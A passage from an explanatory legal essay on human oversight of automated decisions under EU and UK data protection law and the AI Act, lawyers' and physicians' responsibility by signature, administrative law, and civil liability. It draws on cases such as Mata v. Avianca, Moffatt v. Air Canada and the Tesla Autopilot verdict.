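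| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can grant a loan that the software refused |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop | She can hold back all refusals while somebody investigates |

A provider can supply all of these abilities to an officer who never uses any of them. The item on automation bias is the weakest, because knowing about the bias doesn't give an officer time or independent information. Laux and Ruschemeier, cited by Chiodo and colleagues, criticise the Act for focusing on providers and neglecting design and context as causes of the bias. The bank's quota of three hundred letters a day is one such cause, and the provider may never hear of it.

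The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a list of wanted people. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are among the most likely uses, so the exception could remove much of the rule's effect.

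A second person also adds little if both make the same mistakes. Working separately stops one from copying the other, but an unclear photograph can still mislead both.

### What it requires of the deployer, and from when

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, in this case the bank. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must tell applicants that it is using the system.

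Together, the two articles cover the reviewer's support as well as her powers. If an officer has a button that reverses refusals but no time to read a file, the provider may have complied with Article 14 while the bank has failed to give her the support that Article 26 requires. Because the duties are split, the provider and the bank could also each assume that the other verifies dates of birth. To prevent this, the Act requires providers to describe the oversight measures in their instructions, but this works only if the provider thought of the problem and the bank reads the instructions.

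Both articles place legal duties on organisations, not on the reviewer herself. Chiodo and colleagues write that under both laws the human is expected to protect people's rights and interests, and warn that she might have to be "superhuman" to manage it. The warning is fair as a description of her workload, but not of her legal duties. Under the GDPR, the *controller*, the organisation that determines why and how to process the data, must provide the safeguards. Article 14's reference to minimising risks describes the purpose of oversight. They accept elsewhere that the company is responsible for designing the set-up well. A regulator that found an untrained officer confirming letters all day could therefore pursue the bank, and possibly the software company, but these provisions give it no grounds to fine the officer. Her profession or office may impose duties of its own.

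The Act also narrows the gap that Article 22 leaves when a human reviews a case badly. Its Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output as the basis for a significant decision about them. This right covers most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, and it applies even if an officer made the final choice. The bank would have to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to have a person reconsider the result.

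None of these duties applies yet. Most high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, and Digital Policy Alert records that the regulation entered into force on 27 July. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. A bank that refuses a mortgage in December 2026 must therefore comply with the GDPR, but not yet with the AI Act's rules on oversight.

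### How the three set-ups fare under both laws

Chiodo and colleagues argue that Article 22 generally prohibits trivial monitoring and that regulators currently understand meaningful oversight as an endpoint action. They infer from the words "meaningful" and "effective" that trivial monitoring satisfies neither law. The table shows that the set-ups correspond less closely to the two laws' requirements than this suggests. Its entries assume that the decision significantly affects somebody and that the AI system is high-risk.

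| Set-up | Under GDPR Article 22 | Under AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Usually solely automated, because the reviewer cannot change the result | Can suffice where stopping the system prevents the harm |
| Endpoint action | A human decision if the reviewer weighs the case, but solely automated if she routinely follows the machine | Can suffice if she understands the output and is free to reject it |
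| Involved interaction | Uncertain if the software decides after her last answer | Can suffice if she is also able to reject the result or stop the system |

The AI Act is more favourable to trivial monitoring than the paper suggests, because Article 14 expressly mentions a stop button. The power a person needs for effective oversight depends on the harm. If a machine is about to injure someone, stopping it is the most effective thing a person can do, even though the formal definition does not count this as a real query. If a loan has been wrongly refused, stopping the software does little, and the officer needs the power to reverse the refusal.

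Involved interaction is hard to place under Article 22 because the software asks the officer several questions and then calculates the result, so the last step is automated. In the clearest example of a human decision in the data protection authorities' guidelines, a person considers the automated recommendation along with other factors and makes the *final* decision. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and quote the legal scholar Sarra, who says that substantial human intervention at earlier stages "appears to be irrelevant".

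Suppose the officer explains that the date of birth is a typing error, and the software then refuses the loan because of a gap in the applicant's employment. The officer has influenced the decision a great deal, but if she cannot change the refusal, the applicant could plausibly argue that the decision was solely automated. The British wording, which refers to involvement "in the taking of the decision", might be more favourable to the bank. Under either law, the bank is safest if the officer can approve or replace the final result as well as answer the questions.

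### Whether guidance should prefer involved interaction

Chiodo and colleagues want data protection authorities to name the types of set-up in their guidance, require at least an endpoint action and recommend involved interaction. Their best argument is that developers can work out what to build from a requirement for real queries, but not from words like "meaningful" and "effective". They also point out that a person who sees only a credit score cannot tell whether the software has used someone's religion against them, but someone who answers the software's questions along the way might notice.

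Baum and Laux, by contrast, read the wording of Article 22 as requiring a gate, and even an officer who rubber-stamps decisions can serve as one. They read Article 14 as requiring a well-prepared switch. They conclude that this switch, if implemented well, may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 seems to require.

That comparison is between a good switch and a bad gate. Regulators' guidelines already exclude the bad gate, because they require the person to have authority and competence and to consider all the relevant data. Article 14 is also less tied to switches than Baum and Laux suggest. Its warning about automation bias applies particularly where AI gives recommendations to people who then decide, and those people are gates. The two people who must confirm a biometric match are also gates, because the deployer cannot act without them. Baum and Laux could reply that the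 system produces the match without human help, and that the two people are gates only for the action that follows. But the same is true of the loan officer, who decides only after the system has produced a score. Both laws seem to allow a gate to act as an overseer.

Neither paper tests the arrangement it prefers in an experiment, and which is better probably depends on the error. A question about twelve years of tax records could keep one applicant from losing her flat. A prepared overseer who studies a month of refusals would come too late for her, but might notice several taxpaying sixteen-year-olds and have the age rule changed for everyone. Only the overseer is likely to notice that the software treats one district worse than others. An officer who faces several questions on every application may answer them as carelessly as she confirmed the letters.

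A rule that favoured more questions would also be easy to exploit, because a developer could add trivial ones that technically affect the output. The types Chiodo and colleagues propose are more useful for setting a minimum. Guidance could require a company to state which results the reviewer can bring about in each kind of case, and to show her the information she needs to choose between them. It could then require evidence that she catches errors, and let the company decide how many questions the software asks.

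Evidence of performance is hard to judge because, as Baum and Laux note, there is no agreed measure of when a system is safe enough. A regulator would have to choose a threshold, and could reasonably choose a higher one for mortgages than for phone contracts. But the minimum would be useful even before anyone agreed on a threshold. The bank would have to disclose that no officer could lend to an applicant whose recorded age was sixteen, and somebody would then have to consider what happens when the records are wrong.

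## Responsibility by signature or office: lawyers, doctors and officials

The law often makes a person answerable for a decision regardless of how much they influenced it. It does this by requiring someone to sign a document or by assigning the decision to whoever holds a particular office. A law firm partner who signs a brief written by a trainee is answerable for the trainee's mistakes, and would be answerable for software's mistakes in the same way.

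Signing a decision or holding an office makes a person accountable, and sometimes liable, but doesn't settle whether they are morally responsible. The arrangement resembles the promise that Champagne and Tonkens want from generals, because lawyers, doctors and officials accept the duty in advance, when they take up a licence or a post.

### What a lawyer certifies by signing

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every filing to carry the signature of a lawyer, or of the party if she has no lawyer. Whoever presents the document certifies mainly that, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry, it has no improper purpose, its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to. The certification does not guarantee that the document is correct.

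In English law, a *statement of truth* on a claim or defence confirms an honest belief in the facts, while professional conduct rules forbid lawyers to mislead the court or advance arguments that are not properly arguable. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court applied those rules to lawyers' use of AI. A lawyer who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on somebody else's AI research, just as it applies to one who relies on a trainee's work.

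Courts disagree about whether an ordinary signature on a filing is enough. José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires anyone who uses generative AI in a filing to name the tool, identify the passages it produced and certify that they have verified every citation as Rule 11 requires. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state now requires filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

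The Civil Justice Council, an English advisory body, proposes a lighter rule in its interim report *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). A claim or defence would need only the name of the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. Lawyers would have to declare their use of AI mainly where it had generated evidence. The Council expects that it will soon be hard to tell when and how somebody has used AI, because so many legal tools contain it.

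Garfield Law already uses an AI platform to draft simple court documents, and its regulator required it to designate solicitors who remain accountable for professional standards. Putting a notice on every document from such a firm to say that AI had drafted it would not help a judge work out whether anybody had checked the contents, but with a name the judge would at least know whom to ask.

### Sanctions for invented citations

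AI chatbots sometimes invent court cases, with quotations and reference numbers. In the best-known American example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers for a man suing an airline relied on at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer did the research, and the other signed the filing without reading any of the cases.

Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's summary of the ruling in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge found bad faith. He punished the lawyers for failing as gatekeepers and for standing by the fake cases after the other side and the court had questioned them.

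In *Ayinde*, a barrister acting for a homeless man cited cases that did not exist. The first judge to deal with the matter could not establish whether AI was to blame, according to the New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). He still ordered the legal team to pay wasted costs and referred them to their regulators, because they had put fake cases before the court either way. When lawyers are responsible for whatever they sign, investigators therefore have much less need to separate the machine's contribution from the person's.

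The lawyer's state of mind still affects the punishment. She is in contempt of court only if she knew the material was false or lacked an honest belief that it was true, so carelessness is not enough. The New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the two High Court judges decided against contempt proceedings in both *Ayinde* and a second case they heard with it. In the second case, a solicitor had relied on legal research his client had done with AI.

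The judges also looked beyond the people who wrote or signed the documents. They had no reason to suspect the solicitor who ran the *Ayinde* case of deliberately misleading the court, but they referred him to his regulator again. Edge (2025), a barrister who represented him, explains that the referral was partly over what the solicitor had done to check the competence and experience of the barrister in the case. The judges also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to make lawyers comply, and warned that courts would ask in future whether those leaders had done so.

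Some penalties have grown much larger since *Mata*. Heise's *AI hallucinations in court* reports that a federal court in Oregon imposed more than $100,000 in sanctions on one lawyer in 2026. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the false citations.

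By 23 November 2026, Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell during the year from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the final quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and does not think there are many cases, all things considered. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) still considers the problem significant.

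These counts do not clearly show whether signing makes lawyers more careful. Both include people without lawyers, who account for 64 per cent of Lee's 100 confirmed or suspected British entries. Lawyers account for 18 per cent, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI, so the shares do not show which group makes mistakes more often. Cases were still multiplying well after the fine in *Mata* made headlines, which gives little support to the idea that sanctions deter, though there might have been more cases without the threat of them.

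### Physicians who refuse insurance cover

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. California already allowed only licensed professionals to refuse approval when its legislature passed *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024). The law, which has applied since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, must make the decision.

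That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances. A physician who sees only the software's result cannot do this. The insurer must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of whoever was responsible for the refusal. That name is more useful than the name of the loan officer who clicked "confirm", because the caller is a doctor who knows the patient and can recognise a poor medical reason. The patient receives an explanation and instructions for filing a grievance.

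A refusal that skips these steps breaks the law, but the penalties fall on the insurer. The state can fine it for each failure, and a health plan that wilfully breaks the rules commits a crime. The physician's signature therefore identifies who must explain the refusal, while the company bears the financial risk under this law. (A patient harmed by a bad refusal might also have a claim in negligence.)

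The law sets no minimum time for a decision, only a maximum, which is normally five business days, or 72 hours where the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to health. The best-known evidence on how long physicians take comes from ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, which reported in 2023 on internal records from the insurer Cigna. Software flagged claims whose tests did not match the diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors rejected them in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that these reviews came after treatment, so they did not deny anybody care.

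The figures show how little work a doctor's approval can involve, since nobody can consider a recommendation, a medical history and a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds. They come from one company and predate SB 1120, so they are not evidence of how Californian insurers behave under it. State inspectors may examine an insurer's software, but SB 1120 does not expressly require the insurer to record how long its physicians spend on each case.

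Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they try to fix a machine's weaknesses by adding a person and forget that the combination has problems of its own. SB 1120 avoids part of the trap by specifying the physician's expertise and the information to consider, but it lets the insurer set the pace of work. The California Medical Association, a doctors' organisation, sponsored the bill (*CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere*, 2024), so the law may also serve the profession's interest in keeping the power to decide.

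### Officials who rely on a recommendation

Many statutes give a decision to a minister or a public authority. In English law, whoever takes the decision must first make reasonable inquiries. Lawyers call this the *Tameside duty*, after a 1976 House of Lords judgment about a minister who tried to overrule a council's plans for its schools. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

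The duty applies equally when the information comes from a machine. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where the key inputs came from, why they were relevant or how good they were.

But the standard is easy to meet. A court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, as *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* explains. The authority chooses how to inquire and how thoroughly. Information that emerges after the decision counts only if the decision-maker should already have had it. The duty may be stricter where someone's liberty is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case that suggests this for some decisions to detain migrants.

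Suppose the woman recorded as sixteen applies to a council for housing, and its software recommends refusing her because of her age. If her file contains twelve years of tax records and the caseworker accepts the recommendation without asking how old she is, the caseworker has probably breached the duty. If nothing in the file contradicts the date of birth, the refusal is probably lawful. She therefore has a better case against a council that holds more information about her, even if its caseworker was no more careless.

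What the council knows about its software also matters. If an audit reveals frequent errors in dates of birth, the council will find it harder to justify relying on those dates afterwards. The audit would not help someone the council had refused a month earlier, unless the council should have discovered the problem by then. Testing the software therefore exposes an authority to more challenges, which a cautious lawyer might see as a reason to test less.

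Caseworkers may also receive a machine-written summary of the evidence instead of a recommendation. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) criticises the Home Office, the British interior ministry, for lacking adequate safeguards against inaccurate information entering asylum decisions and an adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of those decisions. A caseworker who reads only a summary of an interview cannot tell what it leaves out, and she can check the transcript only if the Home Office gives her the time.

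When a court finds a breach of the Tameside duty, it normally quashes the decision and makes the authority decide again. The caseworker does not pay compensation, and the applicant may receive the same answer after a better inquiry. Responsibility by office therefore lets the applicant challenge an institution, but that institution may never identify who made the mistake.

### A letter that was not a decision

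In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia held that a letter sent in the tax office's name did not bind the office, because nobody had made the decision stated in it. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1,157,000, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer typed some information into a template, and a computer produced a letter stating that the office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest.

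The letter carried a deputy commissioner's signature block, but nobody signed it, and the officer never read it before it went out. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the tax office considered the interest, and he could not explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money from a bank and paid on time. The tax office later cancelled only a small part of the interest.

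All three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but two ruled against him. They held that an official could cancel the interest only by reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it outwardly, and that here only the outward expression existed. They accepted that people might see this as unfair, but thought that such mistakes would be rare and that an agency would usually need evidence to disown its letter.

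Justice Kerr dissented, saying the idea that a decision needs a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He thought a court should consider whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the letter would look like a decision to an outsider. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it without checking. If an agency could disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer had privately intended, nobody could safely rely on its correspondence.

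Australia's highest court, the High Court, refused to hear a further appeal. The Tax Institute (2018) complained in a commentary that legal niceties about whether a decision existed were no practical help in running a modern tax system.

The majority's rule can sometimes help the person affected. If a caseworker approves a refusal without thinking about it, the applicant could argue that nobody has decided her case and that the authority must still consider it. But she would have to prove that the caseworker gave it no thought, while the authority employs the caseworker and holds the records, so the rule is much easier for an agency to use than for a citizen. Britain's Articles 22A to 22D avoid this problem by treating an outcome reached without meaningful human involvement as a decision and giving the person affected rights against it.

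Kerr's approach is also closer to the rule for lawyers. The lawyer who signed the filing in *Mata* had not read the cases either, and he could not have avoided responsibility by arguing that there was no filing without a mental process. An agency that chooses to send template letters is at least as well placed to check them as their recipients are.

### Whether the signer can check

A signature is most useful when the signer has something to lose and a practical way to avoid losing it. A lawyer who may face a fine or a disciplinary hearing has a reason to read the cases she cites, and her opponent knows whom to challenge. The bank could create a similar incentive by making a licensed officer sign every refusal. But if she still had to approve three hundred letters a day from only a name and a score, she would risk her licence over mistakes she could not detect. She might refuse to sign anything,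 or sign everything and hope there were no mistakes.

Of the three professions, only lawyers reliably have the means to do what their signature requires. They can look up a citation in a source independent of the AI tool, often for free and usually before filing, and leave out any case they cannot find. Rule 11 normally makes the lawyer's firm share responsibility for a breach, and the English courts have put pressure on supervisors and heads of chambers, so the people who control a junior lawyer's workload also have a reason to allow time for checking.

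Even lawyers have limited means of checking AI output. The lawyers in *Mata* said their research subscription gave them poor access to federal cases, although that did not excuse citing cases they had never seen. Looking up cases can expose invented citations, but the Civil Justice Council notes that biases an AI model has absorbed from its training data may be harder to spot.

Physicians in California have the expertise, and the law entitles patients to have them consider the relevant records, but the insurer decides how many cases they handle. Officials have the weakest guarantee, because the Tameside duty prescribes no training, documents or time, and a court examines their inquiries only if somebody challenges the decision. California could bring its physicians closer to the position of lawyers by limiting how many refusals one person may sign in a day, or by requiring insurers to record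 how long each review took.

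## Who pays when a supervised system causes harm

The person who signs a decision seldom pays when it goes wrong. Few reviewers could afford to compensate a badly injured person, so victims usually seek compensation from organisations. In most Western legal systems, a victim can argue that the reviewer was negligent, that the employer must pay for the reviewer's negligence, that the organisation using the software was itself negligent, or that the software was a defective product. The last two claims can succeed even if no person took part in the decision.

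### Liability with no human in the decision

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied in time, but the airline refused the refund.

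In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. None of these elements requires an employee to have written or approved the statement.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care over its accuracy, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88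 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The damages should have been C$20 higher, because Rivers made two mistakes of C$10 each in adding up the fares.)

Air Canada would still have had to pay if an employee had approved the chatbot's reply without checking the policy, because the airline would have been responsible for that employee's carelessness. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it rested on the airline's lack of care, so a company that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a similar case.

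California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Baker Botts, bars anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The law creates no new kind of claim, and a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that somebody else was at fault. With that argument barred, a software company can still blame the person who was supposed to check its model, which could make a human in the loop more valuable to Californian defendants than before.

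Some scholars would make owners responsible more generally. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to treat AI systems as medieval English law treated dogs. Whoever ran a low-risk system would have to correct its mistakes and compensate anyone it harmed. One example is a New York City chatbot that told business owners they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. The proposal works less well for what Weinstock and his colleagues call "wolves", dangerous systems that no identifiable person controls, because there is no owner to sue.

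### The same harm with and without a reviewer

The case of the woman recorded as sixteen is a poor one for comparing the four claims because her loss, a flat, was purely financial. English courts rarely allow negligence claims for such losses unless the claimant relied on a statement, as Moffatt did, and product liability law usually excludes them too.

Suppose instead that a hospital uses software to read chest scans, and the software reports a scan with a visible tumour as clear. By the time anyone finds the tumour, the patient needs much more aggressive treatment. The hospital might let the software send its result straight to the patient, or it might require a radiologist to confirm the result first.

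| Claim | If the software reports the result by itself | If a radiologist confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's negligence | There is nobody to sue | Succeeds if she carelessly missed a tumour that she could have found |
| The employer's liability for staff | Succeeds only if another employee was careless, for example in setting up the software | Succeeds if the radiologist was negligent |
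| The hospital's own negligence | Depends on whether a reasonable hospital would have let the software report alone | Depends on whether the hospital gave her the means to check |
| The producer's liability | Succeeds if a defect in the software caused the injury | The same, and her mistake does not reduce what an EU producer owes the patient |

### When the reviewer is negligent

A patient who sues the radiologist has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and that the breach caused the injury. The duty is easy to prove because doctors owe one to their patients. A court decides whether the radiologist breached it by comparing her with a competent colleague doing the same job. If she had the scan on her screen and ten minutes to study it, a competent colleague would have found a visible tumour, so she was negligent to miss it. If her screen showed only the word "clear", no colleague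 could have found it either. A court might still ask whether a competent radiologist would have agreed to confirm scans that she could not see.

Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) presents an article by the legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta, who examines such cases under Spanish and French law. She argues that a person's formal presence is not enough for liability based on fault. A court should ask whether the reviewer had a real capacity to control the process and whether she used it. Silva Urdaneta sets four conditions for having that capacity:

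- access to the relevant information
- a working understanding of the system
- a real possibility of contradicting it
- effective power to intervene

The radiologist who sees only "clear" fails the first condition. One who sees the scan but works for a manager who punishes disagreement arguably fails the third. Silva Urdaneta treats records of who did what as evidence of control rather than part of it, so keeping them is not a fifth condition. Negligence is clearest when a reviewer met all four conditions and still did not look.

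These conditions resemble the ones Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility. If courts adopted them, reviewers would seldom have to pay for harm they couldn't fairly be blamed for. None of the four conditions concerns time, although a radiologist with five seconds per scan hardly has a real possibility of contradicting the system.

Proving causation can be harder than proving carelessness. Suppose even careful radiologists catch only 44 per cent of such errors, the share of planted errors that experts caught in the *EduPanel* study. A careful reading would then probably have missed the tumour, so a court applying the balance of probabilities would award the patient nothing, however careless the radiologist was.

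A court can instead compensate the patient for losing a *chance* of avoiding the injury, which Silva Urdaneta considers appropriate in some cases. If the injury is worth €200,000, the patient receives 44 per cent, or €88,000. French and Spanish courts do this in some medical cases, but English courts have refused to do so for medical injuries. Under the English rule, a hospital is safer from this claim if its review is so difficult that careful staff miss most errors than if its staff could have caught them.

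### When the employer pays for its staff

An injured patient rarely has to seek compensation from the radiologist personally, because the hospital is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if it chose, trained and supervised them well. Software is not an employee, so a vicarious liability claim must show that a person was negligent.

In France, an employer generally cannot avoid liability by proving that it took care, and an employee who acted within the limits of her job generally owes the victim nothing. Spain's civil code lets an employer avoid liability by proving that it took all proper care, but Spanish courts seldom accept that it did. Silva Urdaneta expects the two countries' rules on employers and evidence to lead to materially different outcomes in some cases.

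A vicarious liability claim becomes weaker as the reviewer's working conditions get worse. If the hospital gives the radiologist so little time that nobody could expect her to find the tumour, she has not been negligent, so the hospital is not vicariously liable. The patient then has to show that the hospital itself was at fault.

### When the organisation designed the review badly

A hospital is negligent in its own right if it chooses, tests or uses the software without reasonable care. Reasonable care may not require a human reviewer. If good tests showed that the software missed fewer tumours alone than with a radiologist, leaving the radiologist out could be the reasonable choice.

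Once the hospital has a reviewer, a court can examine the review as well as the software. It can ask how many scans she had to confirm each hour, what her screen showed, and whether anyone ever tested her ability to catch mistakes. The hospital can also hardly argue that it did not foresee missed tumours, since it paid her to look for them.

The AI Act's oversight duties may help the patient here. Silva Urdaneta thinks Articles 14 and 26 could inform a civil court's view of what reasonable care requires, but that breaching them does not by itself make a company liable. A reviewer's lack of control does not automatically make the deployer or provider liable either. The court must determine who controlled the technical and organisational conditions that mattered. If nobody was careless about those conditions, a claim based on fault fails and the patient bears the loss.

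A patient's claim may fail because the hospital and the software company hold all the evidence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to address this in fault-based claims. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts presume causation under specific conditions and order AI providers to hand over evidence. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025 after concluding that governments were unlikely to agree. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of that year, had wanted to continue the work. Claims that a hospital or bank was careless therefore remain subject to 27 different national laws.

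### When the software is defective

The EU has agreed on new rules for producers, who must pay for the harm their defective products cause even if nobody was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May from 9 December. Older products stay under the previous rules. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law. By September 2026, only three had done so and twelve more had drafts, according to Baird (2026).

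A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the producer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and must presume a defect if the producer refuses. The court must presume causation if the product is defective and the injury is of a kind that typically fits the defect. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The producer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

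A single missed tumour does not show that detection software is faulty, because people may not be entitled to expect software that never misses one. If the software is faulty, though, a missed tumour is the kind of injury one would expect it to cause.

The directive explicitly provides that a third party's act or omission does not reduce a producer's liability to the victim, even if it helped cause the harm. If the radiologist should have caught the software's error, the producer still owes the patient full compensation, and can then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

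The radiologist's role is more useful to the producer when it argues that the software was not defective at all. A court has to consider the product's instructions, so the producer can point out that it sold the software as an aid for specialists who examine every scan. But the court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and after decades of research on automation bias, a producer can easily foresee that some specialists will stop examining every scan. The AI Act might eventually strengthen the patient's position too. A court must presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once the Act's oversight rules apply, selling software that a doctor cannot override might count as such a breach.

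A hospital that develops software for its own use counts as the manufacturer under the directive, so it would owe compensation for harm caused by a defect even if it had designed the human review flawlessly.

The directive would not help the woman recorded as sixteen, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a bank's refusal to lend. Her best claim is probably under the GDPR, which the directive does not affect. The GDPR requires the bank to keep personal data accurate, and entitles people to compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules unless the bank proves that it was not in any way responsible. Whether an officer confirmed the refusal would make little difference to that claim.

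### Splitting the cost between a driver and a carmaker

Driver-assistance systems rely on ordinary customers to supervise them. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot could steer and control the speed, but required McGee to watch the road and take over whenever necessary. He had pressed the accelerator to go faster than Autopilot's limit for that road, and was doing 62 miles per hour when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

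The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out facts that favour each side. McGee accepted that reacting to a stop sign was his job, not the car's, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. But the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet, and it neither warned him nor braked. In the three months McGee had owned the car, the system had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue using Autopilot. Tesla had this record but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

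According to the owner's manual, drivers should use Autopilot's steering only on highways and other limited-access roads, yet the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. An earlier Tesla commercial said that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", though there is no evidence that McGee saw it.

The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it did not restrict where drivers could use Autopilot, had no camera to check that they were watching the road, and did not brake automatically for obstacles outside the lane. In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

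The jury set total compensatory damages at $129 million, according to Hoodline's *Miami judge tells Tesla to pay up in 243 million Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla's third came to about $42.6 million, which Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owes about $243 million, nearly twice the total compensatory damages.

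The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, according to Electrek. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

If the new EU directive had governed the crash and a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the two victims the full compensatory amount. It could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. In Florida, the victims could get the other two thirds only from McGee's settlement, whatever its amount.

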